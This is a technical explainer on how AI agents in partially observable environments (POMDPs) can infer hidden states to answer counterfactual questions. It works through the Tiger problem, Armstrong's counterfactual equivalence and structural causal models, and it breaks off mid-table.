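# Identifying the hidden structure of an environment so that an AI agent can answer counterfactual questions

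## Hidden states, beliefs and counterfactual questions

An AI agent takes actions in an environment and receives observations, which rarely include everything that matters. A boat's autopilot, for example, does not observe the current. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened under a different action, given what actually happened. Would the boat have reached the buoy on a different heading? The answer depends on the current, so to answer correctly the agent needs a model of the part of the environment it cannot observe. It usually has to build that model from its own actions and observations, which is difficult because quite different hidden structures can produce the same observations.

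### The formal model

The usual formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which operations researchers developed. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) connected their work to planning in AI. Its opening example is a robot that uses a map to find its way around a large office building. The robot sometimes rolls past the intersection where it should stop, and its sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner. At some point the evidence may show that it is almost certainly in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh.

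A POMDP consists of

- a set of states, the possible conditions of the environment (for the robot, the places where it might be);
- a set of actions;
- a set of observations;
- a transition model T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
- an observation model O(o | s), the probability of observation o in state s;
- a starting distribution T₀(s), the probability of each state at the outset.

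The agent never sees the state itself. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. Kaelbling and colleagues also include a reward for each state and action, which the agent tries to maximise, and let the observation depend on the latest action as well as the state. Both differences are minor, because the state can always include the latest action, and the reward can be treated as one more thing the agent observes, as Armstrong (2018) does in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, which leaves out the reward function.

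The environment starts in a state s₀ and the agent receives a first observation o₀. On each turn after that the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives another observation. The sequence so far, o₀ a₁ o₁ a₂ o₂ … aₜ oₜ, is the history hₜ. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. Environment and policy together determine how probable every history is:

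P(hₜ | π) = Σ T₀(s₀) O(o₀ | s₀) ∏ π(aₖ | hₖ₋₁) T(sₖ | sₖ₋₁, aₖ) O(oₖ | sₖ)

The product is over the turns k = 1 to t, and the sum is over every sequence of hidden states the environment might have passed through. The hidden states appear only inside the sum. Someone who watches the agent for long enough can estimate the total but cannot observe the separate terms.

### Beliefs and the Tiger problem

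An agent that reacts only to its latest observation will do the same thing in every place that looks the same. To do better, it has to use its history, which grows with every turn. The agent can summarize this history compactly as a belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given the history. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that once the agent has the correct belief, further detail about its past actions and observations would give it no more information about the current state.

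Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′ after an action a and an observation o:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum over all old states s carries the old belief forward through the transition model. The factor in front of it gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely. The divisor, which is the same for every s′, makes the new probabilities add to 1.

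An example from the same paper has four squares in a row, with the goal in the third. The other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. An agent that runs into the end of the row stays put. The agent starts out believing it is equally likely to be in any of the three non-goal squares, then moves east and does not see the goal. Its probabilities of being in each square, in order, are now 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. It moves east again, still does not see the goal, and the probabilities become 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent has learned where it probably is from identical observations, because under the transition model a move east from the second square would probably have reached the goal.

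The Tiger problem, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, has become a standard example and is easy to work through by hand. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. It can open either door or listen. The reward is +10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. Listening doesn't move the tiger, and it indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

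At the outset the belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.5. Suppose the agent listens and hears "left". A tiger on the left would produce that report with probability 0.85 and a tiger on the right with probability 0.15, so the new belief is

(0.85 × 0.5) ÷ (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

After a second "left", the same calculation starts from 0.85 and gives 0.7225 ÷ 0.745, or about 0.97. Reports on opposite sides cancel, so the belief depends only on how many more reports there are for one side than for the other. A "right" at this point would therefore take the belief back to 0.85.

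| Reports so far | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | −45 |
| one "left" | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| two "lefts" | 0.97 | +6.7 |

The agent needs more than one report before opening a door, because the penalty is ten times the prize. With a single decision left, opening a door is better than listening only when the agent's belief in one side exceeds 0.9. Kaelbling and colleagues found that, over a long run, the best policy is to listen until one side leads by two reports. When they lowered the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the necessary lead rose to five.

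This is still the standard framework for agents that learn. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes the loop between an agent and its surroundings as a POMDP in which the agent updates its belief using Bayes' rule. "World model" is the current name for an internal simulator of an environment, usually a neural network.

### Prediction, intervention and counterfactual

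Three kinds of question about an environment sound alike but require different things to answer. The Tiger problem can illustrate all three with an agent that follows the long-run policy and has just heard its first "left".

*What will I observe?* The answer is a prediction that assumes the agent follows its usual policy, which here is to listen again. The chance of hearing a second "left" is then 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15, or 0.745.

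*What would happen if I opened the right door now?* This is an interventional question about an action that the agent's policy would not choose at this point. The agent would meet the tiger with probability 0.15. Counting how often opened doors had a tiger behind them in the agent's past would give a misleading estimate of about 3%, because the agent opens doors only after a lead of two.

*What would have happened had I opened the left door, given what I saw?* Suppose the agent hears "left" a second time, opens the right door and loses 100. Just before it opened the door, the expected reward for opening the left one was about −97. After the loss, the agent can be certain that opening the left door at that moment would have earned +10, because the loss showed that the tiger had been on the right all along and that both reports had been wrong. The agent must see its reward to know this, since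 in the original problem the sound that follows the opening of a door carries no information. The answer also helps in judging the decision, because it shows that the agent was unlucky, though it acted sensibly on a belief of 0.97 that the tiger was on the left.

The agent can't answer the counterfactual question from its current belief, because the tiger moved at random when the door opened and the belief about where it is now is back at 0.5. The agent needs the probability of an earlier state given everything that came later. Armstrong shows how to calculate this for the starting state by multiplying each possible state's starting probability by the probability of the whole history given that state, then rescaling so that the results sum to 1. The policy cancels out because the agent chooses its actions without seeing the state.

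Even knowing exactly where the tiger is does not answer every counterfactual question. If the agent had listened a third time instead of opening the door, it would have heard "right" with probability 0.85 and then kept listening, but it might also have heard a third false "left".

The boat is a case where the hidden factor is a disturbance that strikes during the move. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses it to state the same distinction in symbols. Let the next state be a fixed function of the present state, the action and a hidden disturbance ε, here the current:

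sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ, εₜ)

Predicting the next state means estimating P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ) under whatever policy produced the data. Predicting the effect of an intervention means estimating P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, do(aₜ = a′)), where "do" marks an action that someone imposes. This distribution averages over all the currents the boat might meet. The counterfactual is F(sₜ, a′, εₜ), where εₜ is the same current that pushed the boat the first time. Nobody can know that current before the trip, but it can be inferred afterwards, at least in part, from where the boat ended up.

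The paper's hindsight planning test shows how much this helps. After a simulated system had missed its goal, the task was to find the action that would have reached it. A planner with the true simulator, but without the observed outcome, succeeded in 14–23% of events, while a learned model that used the outcome succeeded in 35–69%. The learned model's physics was less accurate, but it did better because the outcome gave it information about what had happened on that occasion. The test used short simulated movements, where the outcome provides a good deal of information about the disturbance behind it, so the gap could well be smaller elsewhere.

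### Why the hidden part matters, and who raised the problem

An agent could in principle handle prediction and intervention without representing the tiger. If it had a table giving the probability of each observation for every history and next action, it could look up anything it wanted to know before acting. But no history in the table has the agent opening both doors at the same moment, so the table doesn't connect the result of opening one door to what would have happened had the agent opened the other. The tiger connects them, because it was in the same place whichever door the agent chose. A model has to represent something like it to use evidence from the action taken to answer questions about the action not taken. The agent cannot always infer this connection from the table, since two environments with identical tables may have different counterfactuals. *Counterfactual World Models*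 contains a proof that training on records of what happened cannot by itself determine the counterfactuals, whatever the amount of data or the size of the model. Designers usually train a world model to predict along the trajectories it was shown. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) calls this "necessary but incomplete", because an agent that reasons about its actions also needs to predict what other actions would lead to.

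People ask counterfactual questions to explain failures, to judge untried policies, and to define what an agent should learn about its own goal. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) formalizes explanation as finding the fewest changes to the actions taken that would have led to a better outcome.

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came to counterfactuals in POMDPs through work on how agents learn goals. With Jan Leike and Laurent Orseau, Armstrong was studying agents that do not know their reward function and must learn it as they act, for instance by questioning or watching people. Armstrong set out the POMDP formalism for this work in a forum note of 2 June 2017, *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*. In a companion note the same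 day, Armstrong considered how an agent that has been through one history could find the probability of another that begins with the same turns and then diverges. Armstrong's answer relied on the hidden state at the point of divergence. The note already included two environments that no agent could tell apart by acting in them, but whose counterfactuals differed.

The paper followed in January 2018. Judea Pearl developed causal graphs for questions of this kind, and they suit systems whose causal structure is already explicit. The causal structure of a POMDP is less explicit, and Armstrong observed that theorists had given the matter little attention, despite all the practical work on POMDPs. The paper also changed the test for whether two environments are the same. The earlier test used one agent looking back on its own history. In the new test, several agents share a single environment,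 including the outcome of each chance event, and two environments count as the same if the agents could not tell them apart by comparing what they saw.

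## What a counterfactual question requires of the model

To answer a counterfactual question, an agent has to keep everything that its action did not affect and recompute the rest. Judea Pearl's standard procedure, described in *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022), does this in three steps. The agent uses what happened to infer what was hidden (*abduction*), replaces its choice with the alternative (*action*) and runs the altered model forward (*prediction*). The paper gives the example of a farmer whose colleague slips on a wet path and breaks an arm. To judge whether the path would have been less slippery with the sprinkler off, the farmer has to keep that day's rain, take away the sprinkler's water and work out how wet the path would have been.

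An interventional question needs only action and prediction, averaged over all the weather there might be.

### Inferring the hidden state

In a POMDP, abduction begins with the hidden state. Suppose an agent has lived through a history hₙ and asks what would have happened had it acted differently after turn t. Let h′ be an alternative history that matches hₙ up to turn t and then departs from it. Armstrong's formula for the counterfactual probability of h′ is

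C(h′ | hₙ) = Σ P(sₜ = s | hₙ) × P(h′ | hₜ, sₜ = s)

The sum is over every hidden state s the environment might have been in at turn t. The formula needs no policy because h′ already includes the new actions.

The factor P(sₜ = s | hₙ) corresponds to abduction. It is the agent's belief at turn t, updated by Bayes' rule with everything the agent observed later. The other factor covers action and prediction, and comes from running the transition and observation models from state s under the new actions.

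In the Tiger problem, an agent that hears the tiger on the left once assigns probability 0.85 to the tiger being there. The expected value of opening the left door is then 0.85 × (−100) + 0.15 × 10 = −83.5. Suppose the agent opens the right door instead and receives +10. It could receive that reward only if the tiger were on the left, so the abduction factor is 1 for that state and 0 for the other, and the counterfactual value of opening the left door is −100.

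Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, use the terms "what-if" and "hindsight" for this difference. A hockey player who wonders "What if I had taken a shot instead of passing?" is asking a what-if question. If the player adds "I failed to score", it becomes a hindsight question. In the Tiger problem, −83.5 answers the what-if question and −100 the hindsight question. Weaker evidence than a reward gives values in between:

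| What happened after the first "left" | Probability that the tiger was on the left | Value of having opened the left door instead |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0.85 | −83.5 |
| the agent listened and heard "left" | 0.97 | −96.7 |
| the agent listened and heard "right" | 0.50 | −45 |
| the agent opened the right door and received +10 | 1 | −100 |
| the agent opened the right door and lost 100 | 0 | +10 |

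The hindsight values average out to the what-if value. An agent that listens again hears "left" with probability 0.745 and "right" with probability 0.255, and 0.745 × (−96.7) + 0.255 × (−45) is −83.5. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) prove in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* that this holds for any intervention, provided that the model used for the inference correctly describes the process that produced the observations. If an agent's hindsight answers, averaged over many episodes, differ from its what-if answers, something in its model is wrong.

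### Repeating the same action

Armstrong's formula infers the hidden state at the point of divergence and draws everything after that afresh, so it gives a fresh-noise counterfactual. This gives an odd result when the "alternative" action is the one the agent actually took. For example, an agent presses a button, and a fair coin toss determines whether the environment moves to a red room or a green room. The room is green. If we ask what would have happened had the agent pressed the same button, the formula gives green a probability of 0.5, because the state before the press contains no information about the toss. A same-noise counterfactual also infers the toss and keeps it fixed, so green is certain. After ten such presses, the fresh-noise probability of getting the same ten rooms would be 1 in 1,024.

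Both answer reasonable questions. The fresh-noise answer describes what would happen if the agent could return to that moment and let chance run again, while the same-noise answer describes that one occasion with only the action changed. The difference matters when someone wants to know whether an action was to blame for a bad result. Suppose the agent lands in the red room and loses one point. Rerunning the same button press with fresh noise would improve the result by half a point on average. Comparing the actual result with a fresh-noise rerun of a different action would therefore mix this change in luck with the effect of the action.

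The two kinds of counterfactual agree about the doors in the Tiger problem because the tiger's location fully determines what happens when a door is opened. They would also agree about the button if somebody had tossed the coin beforehand and hidden the result. The result would then be part of the hidden state, and we would infer it using Armstrong's formula. So whether something counts as state or noise depends partly on how the modeller describes the environment.

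### Writing the noise into the model

Same-noise counterfactuals need a model in which the noise appears explicitly. In a structural causal model, or SCM, every variable is a fixed function of its causes and a noise variable, and the noise variables are independent of each other. Buesing and colleagues show that any POMDP can take this form:

sₖ = f(sₖ₋₁, aₖ, uₖ)

oₖ = g(sₖ, vₖ)

aₖ = π(hₖ₋₁, wₖ)

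Here uₖ is the noise in the environment's transition, vₖ is the noise in the observation, and wₖ is the noise in the agent's choice. Trying another policy means replacing π and keeping f and g unchanged.

Finding a suitable f is easy. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013; written in 2000) gives the example of an action that leads to one state with probability 1/3 and to another with probability 2/3. If a random number between 0 and 1 is at most 1/3, f returns the first state, and otherwise it returns the second. With more outcomes, each gets an interval as long as its probability. Buesing and colleagues prove that this method works for every variable in a POMDP, whatever its distribution.

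Abduction now means working out which values of the noise are compatible with the record. When the agent can see the state, it can do this one turn at a time. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* describes how to infer the probabilities of uₖ from each observed transition, then use them to work out where any other state and action would have led on that turn. The results for all the turns form a "counterfactual MDP", a copy of the environment whose transition probabilities vary from turn to turn according to the noise inferred from the original episode. In a POMDP, the agent has to infer states and noise together, and a single turn may reveal little about either, though the later history can help with both.

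An agent may also keep some of the inferred noise and redraw the rest. Buesing and colleagues prove that any such mixture gives the correct interventional probabilities on average over many records, again if the model is correct. They keep the environment's noise and redraw the agent's. Armstrong's formula amounts to keeping the noise up to turn t and redrawing the noise after it. Someone who only wants to know how well a policy does on average can therefore use either kind of counterfactual, but the choice can change the answers to questions about particular occasions.

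### One set of probabilities, several mechanisms

An SCM always exists, but it is not unique. Ng and Jordan note that there will often be many functions to choose from, and they leave the choice to the user. Every choice is correct in principle for their purpose, which is to estimate how well policies do on average, but different choices can give opposite answers to a counterfactual question that keeps the noise the same.

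In the Tiger problem, 15% of the reports are wrong, and different mechanisms could cause these errors. The agent may sometimes confuse left and right. Or a clatter may drown out the tiger. On 15% of turns it comes from the left and the agent hears "left" wherever the tiger is, on another 15% it comes from the right and the agent hears "right", and on the remaining 70% the agent hears correctly. Either way, the reports are 85% accurate. Suppose the tiger was on the right, the agent opened the left door and won, and the tiger then moved to the left. The agent listens and hears "right", which is wrong. If it had left the door shut on the previous turn, the tiger would still have been on the right. The agent would then have heard "left" if the error came from confusing the two sides, but "right" if it came from a clatter on the right. Playing the game for longer cannot show which mechanism is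 at work, because the tiger is never on both sides during the same turn.

Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, first published in 1994, use an example to show that the answer to a counterfactual question can depend on why someone acts as they do. Bob attends 90% of the parties Ann attends and stays away from 90% of the parties she misses. Tonight both are absent, and the question is whether Bob would have come if Ann had. If Bob's occasional absences from parties Ann attends are due to illness or work, the probability is 90%. If he misses them only when he is angry with Ann, and on those days does the opposite of whatever she does, the probability is 100%. An angry Bob would have come tonight because Ann was absent, so his absence shows that he was not angry and would have come if she had.

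Balke and Pearl reduce all the possible reasons for Bob's behaviour to four response functions: Bob never comes, always comes, comes exactly when Ann does, or comes exactly when she doesn't. Whatever the noise consists of, it determines which of the four applies on a given night. The answer to the counterfactual question depends on the probability of each function, which the known percentages limit but do not determine.

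### Whether the noise is real

Pearl thinks the noise represents real details that nobody recorded, such as a patient's physiology and medical history. Since 2000, the statistician Philip Dawid has objected that such details need not exist, and that counterfactuals are meaningless when they don't. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) accepts Dawid's doubts about the noise but argues that counterfactuals make sense without it.

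Beckers's case against the noise starts from a fully deterministic mechanism, so it does not depend on quantum physics. It shows that a coarser description of the mechanism can contain chance that no realistic variable would remove. Suppose, for example, that the face of a die is the finest description there is, and that some effect copies the face. In a model that records only whether the face is a six, the effect is random among the other five values when the face is not a six. A noise variable that removed this randomness would need several values. Beckers requires that any value of one variable be able to occur with any value of another, so the noise would also take several values when the face is a six. Those values would divide the six into finer cases, which by assumption do not exist. One could avoid this conclusion, as Beckers acknowledges, by denying that a finest level of description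 exists. One could also drop the strict requirement that variables combine freely.

Ng and Jordan point out that most software simulators already call a random number generator, so a programmer only has to make those numbers an input. The programmer can then store the noise as a list of numbers and reuse it. Beckers, who has applied the theory to language models, would treat the generator as an implementation detail that does not affect what the probabilistic model means. That seems right for someone asking what the model's probabilities imply, but an engineer replaying a failed run has good reason to keep the numbers.

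Beckers proposes a rule that lies between fresh noise and same noise. If the inputs to a mechanism are the same as they actually were, its outcome stays the same. If any input differs, the outcome has the probability it had beforehand. Pressing the same button again is certain to give green, while pressing a different button gets a new toss. Bob would have come with probability 90%. In the last Tiger example, the agent would have heard "right" with probability 0.85. Beckers proves that, for the usual questions, the rule agrees with Galhotra and Halpern's 2024 rule, under which the outcomes for different inputs are independent.

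This independence is safe to assume only if the model is causally complete, meaning that it leaves out no cause that could carry information from one outcome to another. If a model of the Tiger problem leaves out the tiger and treats the reward behind each door as a separate matter of chance, the rule still values the left door at −83.5 after the right door has paid +10, when its true value is −100. With the rule, the agent doesn't need to know the noise, but it does need to get the hidden states right.

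### Environment policies

Armstrong reaches a similar position from the side of POMDPs, using what the paper calls an environment policy. An ordinary policy settles what the agent does in every situation. An environment policy settles what the environment does, by listing in advance how every random draw would turn out. For m turns of interaction it contains

- one starting state;
- a next state for every combination of state, action and turn;
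- an observation for every combination of state and turn.

For the Tiger problem, the list would give the tiger's starting place, where the tiger would go if the agent opened a door on any given turn, and what the agent would hear on each turn with the tiger on either side. Most entries never apply, because they concern states the environment does not reach or actions the agent does not take. An environment policy is in effect a response function like Bob's, but for the whole environment.

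The probability of a list is the product of the probabilities of its entries, which come from T₀, T and O. A list and a deterministic policy for the agent together determine a single history. An agent that has observed a history can therefore use Bayes' rule to work out which lists are still possible and how probable each one is. It can then look up what another action would have led to under each of those lists. This is the three-step procedure, with the list as the hidden variable to infer.

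The list also gives a precise meaning to the idea of several agents sharing one environment. They share a list, so two agents that are in the same state on the same turn and take the same action will move to the same next state and observe the same thing there. Armstrong calls two environments counterfactually equivalent if, for any group of agents with any policies, the joint probability of what they all observe is the same in both:

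Σ P(list) × P(h₁ | list, π₁) × P(h₂ | list, π₂) × …

The sum is over all lists, and h₁, h₂, … are the agents' histories under their policies π₁, π₂, …. With a single agent, the sum is the ordinary probability of a history, so counterfactually equivalent environments are always observationally equivalent. The converse is false, as Armstrong shows with three small environments.

The probability of a list is the product of the probabilities of its entries, so the entries are independent. In a given state, the result of one action therefore tells us nothing about what another action would have done on the same turn. Armstrong does not argue for this assumption, which matches the rule that Beckers defends at length. In this framework, any link between the results of different actions has to come from the hidden state, so a modeller who believes in the clatter must include it in the states, alongside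 the tiger.

### Moving all the chance to the start

Armstrong's main theorem is that for any POMDP and any finite number of turns m, there is a counterfactually equivalent POMDP in which only the starting state is random. Each state of the new environment has three parts: a state of the old environment, a complete environment policy (the list) and a turn counter. The list is drawn at the start with the probability it had in the old environment, and it specifies the old starting state. After each action, the list determines the next old state and the observation, the counter goes up by one, and the list stays the same.

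An agent in the new environment with a given list sees exactly what it would have seen in the old environment if the draws had come out as listed. Each list has the same probability in both environments, so the joint probabilities for any group of agents match term by term.

In the new environment, fresh-noise and same-noise counterfactuals give the same answer, because there is no noise left to redraw. After one green room, the starting state under Armstrong's formula must be one in which the button leads to green, so a second try would also lead to green. In the original environment the formula gave 0.5, although the two environments are counterfactually equivalent. So the fresh-noise answer depends on how the modeller writes the environment, even when no group of agents could tell the versions apart.

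The construction is far too large to use directly. Armstrong's example has five states and two actions, each with two equally likely outcomes. The agent can see the state and chooses once. Each list names one of five starting states and assigns one of five next states to each of the ten pairs of state and action, so there are 5 × 5¹⁰ lists, or 48,828,125. Combining each list with one of five old states and one of two counter values gives 488,281,250 states. Only four of the lists can occur, one for each pairing of an outcome of one action with an outcome of the other. A deterministic version built by hand needs eight states, made up of four starting states and the four outcomes. With a second turn, the number of lists would rise to 5²¹, about 477 trillion, and with no limit on the number of turns, the set of states becomes infinite.

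The choice of deterministic version matters little. Two starting states belong to the same group if they would produce the same history under every deterministic policy. Armstrong proves that each group has the same total probability in every deterministic version. To answer same-noise questions, an agent therefore needs the probabilities of these groups. The example has four groups, each with probability 1/4.

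Ng and Jordan had already made POMDPs deterministic in a way that takes less computation. Their starting state contains a sequence of random numbers, and the environment uses one on each turn. They sample a modest number of these sequences, which they call scenarios, and test every candidate policy on the same ones. This preserves the average reward of every policy, which is all they need. It does not always preserve counterfactuals in Armstrong's sense, because a single number determines what every action would do on that turn. If two actions each have two equally likely outcomes, and both outcomes change when the random number passes 0.5, the result of one action reveals what the other would have led to, so only two of the four pairs of outcomes can occur. Giving every combination of state, action and turn its own random number would restore the independence. A program can draw each number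 when an agent first needs it instead of generating the whole list in advance.

### What the agent has to learn

Schulte and Poupart show that if an agent learns from its own experience, conditional probabilities are enough to answer prediction, intervention and what-if questions. Such an agent knows what it based its choices on, so a factor hidden from it cannot have influenced both the choice and the outcome. Even for this agent, conditional probabilities are not enough to answer hindsight questions.

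A model can predict observations with the right probabilities and still have the wrong hidden states. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) describes two POMDPs with the same probabilities for all future observations under any sequence of actions, although their hidden states change in different ways. The transitions differ among aliased states, which are hidden states with the same observation probabilities.

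An agent can answer a fresh-noise counterfactual if it knows the hidden states and their transitions. To answer a same-noise counterfactual, it must also know how the same random draw would have turned out under different actions, or assume, as Armstrong and Beckers do, that those outcomes are independent.

| Question | Example from the Tiger problem | What the agent must learn |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | What will I hear next? | The probability of each observation after each history, under its usual policy |
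| Intervention or what-if | What would I get if I opened the left door now? | The same probabilities for every action, including actions that its policy would not choose |
| Fresh-noise counterfactual | The right door paid +10. What would the left door have given me? | The hidden states, with their transition and observation models |
| Same-noise counterfactual | I misheard. Would I still have misheard if my last action had left the tiger on the other side? | The hidden states and models, and how the same noise acts in different states and under different actions |

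## What observation alone cannot settle

Suppose an agent can act in an environment for as long as it likes, restart it at will and record every observation. It will eventually learn the probability of each sequence of observations under each sequence of actions. It can learn nothing further from single runs, because each run only adds another sequence of actions and observations to the record.

Two environments are *observationally equivalent* if they agree on all these probabilities. In Armstrong's definition, environments μ and μ* must have the same actions and the same observations, and must satisfy

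μ(h | hₜ, π) = μ*(h | hₜ, π)

for every policy π and any two histories hₜ and h. If the equation holds only for the first m turns, the environments are m-equivalent. The word "observational" is a little misleading, since the agent does more than watch. It may try any policy it likes and still be unable to tell which environment it is in.

Equivalent environments can differ in the names of their states, how states that look alike behave, how the outcomes of different actions are linked, and how many states there are. All of these differences except the names can change the answer to a counterfactual question.

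### Names of the states

An agent's observations do not determine which hidden state is number 1 and which is number 2. In the Tiger problem, one model may use 1 for "tiger on the left" and another may use 2. The states of a three-state model can be numbered in six ways, and those of a ten-state model in more than three and a half million. Every numbering gives the same answers, because the formulas for predictions and counterfactuals add up terms for every state, and the order of the terms does not change the sum. Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, therefore measure the error in a learned model only after matching its states to the true ones.

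State names matter when someone refers to a state by number, for instance to reward the agent for reaching state 3. They first have to work out from the observations which state that is, and aliased states make this difficult.

### States that look alike

*Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* gives a pair of observationally equivalent POMDPs that differ by more than names. Each has three positions and three actions:

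- *sense* reads 1 in position 1 and 0 in the other two, and leaves the agent where it is;
- *reset* gives the same reading and then puts the agent in position 1;
- *float′* always reads 0 and moves the agent at random.

Positions 2 and 3 are aliased, since every action gives the same reading in both. (In the problem that the paper adapts, the agent also earns a reward for acting in position 2. An agent that saw this reward could tell the two positions apart, but the pair leaves rewards out.) The POMDPs differ only in where float′ takes the agent:

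| Starting position | First POMDP: chance of moving to 1, 2, 3 | Second POMDP: chance of moving to 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.074, 0.526 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0, 0.474, 0.526 |
| 3 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.475, 0.399, 0.126 |

Suppose the agent resets, floats twice and senses. In the first POMDP, it can return to position 1 on the second float if the first float left it in position 1 or position 2, so the chance of reading 1 is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.41. In the second, the first float must leave it in position 1 or position 3, and the chance is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.526 × 0.475, which is also 0.41. The chances match because the agent is slightly more likely to reach position 3 in the second POMDP than position 2 in the first, but slightly less likely to return from there to position 1.

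The paper proves that the two agree in this way for every sequence of actions. The proof uses a matrix P with rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.95, 0.05). If T is the first transition matrix for float′, the second is

T′ = P T P⁻¹.

If the last row of P were (0, 1, 0), P would only swap the names of positions 2 and 3. The actual entries of 0.95 and 0.05 add a slight blend to the swap.

To see why no prediction changes, let b(s) be the agent's belief that it is in state s, and let f(s) be the probability of some future observations, under some planned actions, starting from s. The prediction is Σ b(s) f(s), which is the row vector b times the column vector f. Switching from the first POMDP to the second turns b into bP⁻¹ and f into Pf, so the prediction becomes bP⁻¹Pf, which equals bf because P⁻¹ and P cancel. The readings stay the same because P blends only positions that give the same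 readings.

The paper compares the two POMDPs only by their observations, but working out a counterfactual takes only a few more lines. Suppose the agent resets, floats twice, senses and reads 1. If it had instead sensed, floated and sensed again after the first float′, how likely is it that the last reading would have been 1? The fresh-noise calculation goes as follows.

| Step | First POMDP | Second POMDP |
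|---|---|---|
| Belief in positions 1, 2, 3 after the first float′ | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.074, 0.526 |
| Chance of floating from each position to position 1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0.475 |
| Chance of the reading that occurred | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Belief about the same moment, given that reading | 0.390, 0.610, 0 | 0.390, 0, 0.610 |
| Chance that the last alternative reading is 1 | 0.461 | 0.446 |

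The last row is the revised belief multiplied by the chances in the second row, because the extra sensing does not move the agent. Without revising the belief after seeing the outcome, the answer would have been 0.41 for both POMDPs. The two POMDPs give the same probabilities for the results of running the alternative plan from a fresh reset, however many times the agent runs it. They differ only on what would have happened under that plan on the occasion when the other plan led to a 1.

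### Two futures from one state

The disagreement arises because a prediction involves one future and a counterfactual involves two. Let f(s) now be the probability, from state s, of what actually happened next, and let g(s) be the probability of what might have happened instead. Armstrong's fresh-noise formula becomes

Σ b(s) f(s) g(s) ÷ Σ b(s) f(s).

The data determine the denominator, which is an ordinary prediction, but not always the numerator, in which two futures start from the same hidden state. No run contains both futures, because the agent has left that state by the time it has lived through one of them. The change of basis that preserves every Σ b(s) f(s) also need not preserve a sum whose terms have three factors.

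In the example, f and g are equal, so the chance of returning to position 1 is squared in the sum. The sum is 0.4 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.189 in the first POMDP and 0.4 × 0.4² + 0.526 × 0.475² = 0.183 in the second. Dividing each sum by 0.41 gives the two answers in the table.

The gap of 0.015 is small, but its size depends on the choice of 0.95 in the matrix P. Replacing 0.95 with q and 0.05 with 1 − q gives a valid POMDP for any q from 5/6 to 5/4, and all of these POMDPs make identical predictions. The answer to the counterfactual question is (0.064 + 0.125q) ÷ 0.41, which ranges from 0.410 to 0.537. Without hindsight the chance is 0.41, so hindsight could make almost no difference or raise the chance to more than a half.

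Some counterfactuals have the same answer in every version of the model. If the agent asks what it would have read had it sensed straight after the first float′, the answer is always 0.390, because that reading is the same in positions 2 and 3. More generally, the sum is the same in every version if one of the two futures is equally likely from all the states that the change of basis blends. An agent that knows which of its states are aliased can therefore tell which of its answers to trust.

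A predictive state representation (PSR) is a model whose state is a set of predictions about future observations. It lets an agent avoid hidden states, but it cannot supply the missing answer because it provides only the sums with two factors. The two POMDPs have the same PSR, apart from the choice of which predictions to store.

The two POMDPs are also observationally equivalent but not counterfactually equivalent. Counterfactual equivalence requires that what several agents sharing the same random draws would jointly observe has the same probabilities in both environments. Suppose two agents share one of these environments, and both reset and float. Then one floats and senses, while the other senses, floats and senses. The agents are in the same position after the first float, but their later moves are independent because they float on different turns. The probability that both agents'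 final readings are 1 is 0.189 in the first POMDP and 0.183 in the second.

### Linked outcomes

A customer buys scratch cards in pairs, scratches one card from each pair, and hands the other back. Each card wins half the time. The printer may decide each card separately, or may print pairs in which both cards win or both lose. The customer can't find out which, even after years of comparing left-hand cards with right-hand ones, because they never see both results from the same pair.

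In each of Armstrong's three environments, the agent chooses once between actions a⁰ and a¹. Action a⁰ leads to state s⁰⁰ or s⁰¹, and action a¹ leads to s¹⁰ or s¹¹, with the two states in each pair equally likely. The agent then sees which state it has reached.

- In μ there is one starting state, and chance decides the outcome after the agent acts.
- In μ′ there are two starting states, which look the same and are equally likely. The starting state settles where a⁰ would lead. The outcome of a¹ is still random.
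- In μ″ there are again two starting states that look the same, but the starting state settles both outcomes. One start leads to s⁰⁰ or s¹⁰, depending on the action, and the other leads to s⁰¹ or s¹¹.

All three are observationally equivalent, since each action leads to each of its outcomes half the time. To compare them counterfactually, let two agents share the environment and take different actions:

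| Environment | States | Chance that a⁰ leads to s⁰⁰ and a¹ to s¹¹ | Given that a⁰ led to s⁰⁰, chance that a¹ would have led to s¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
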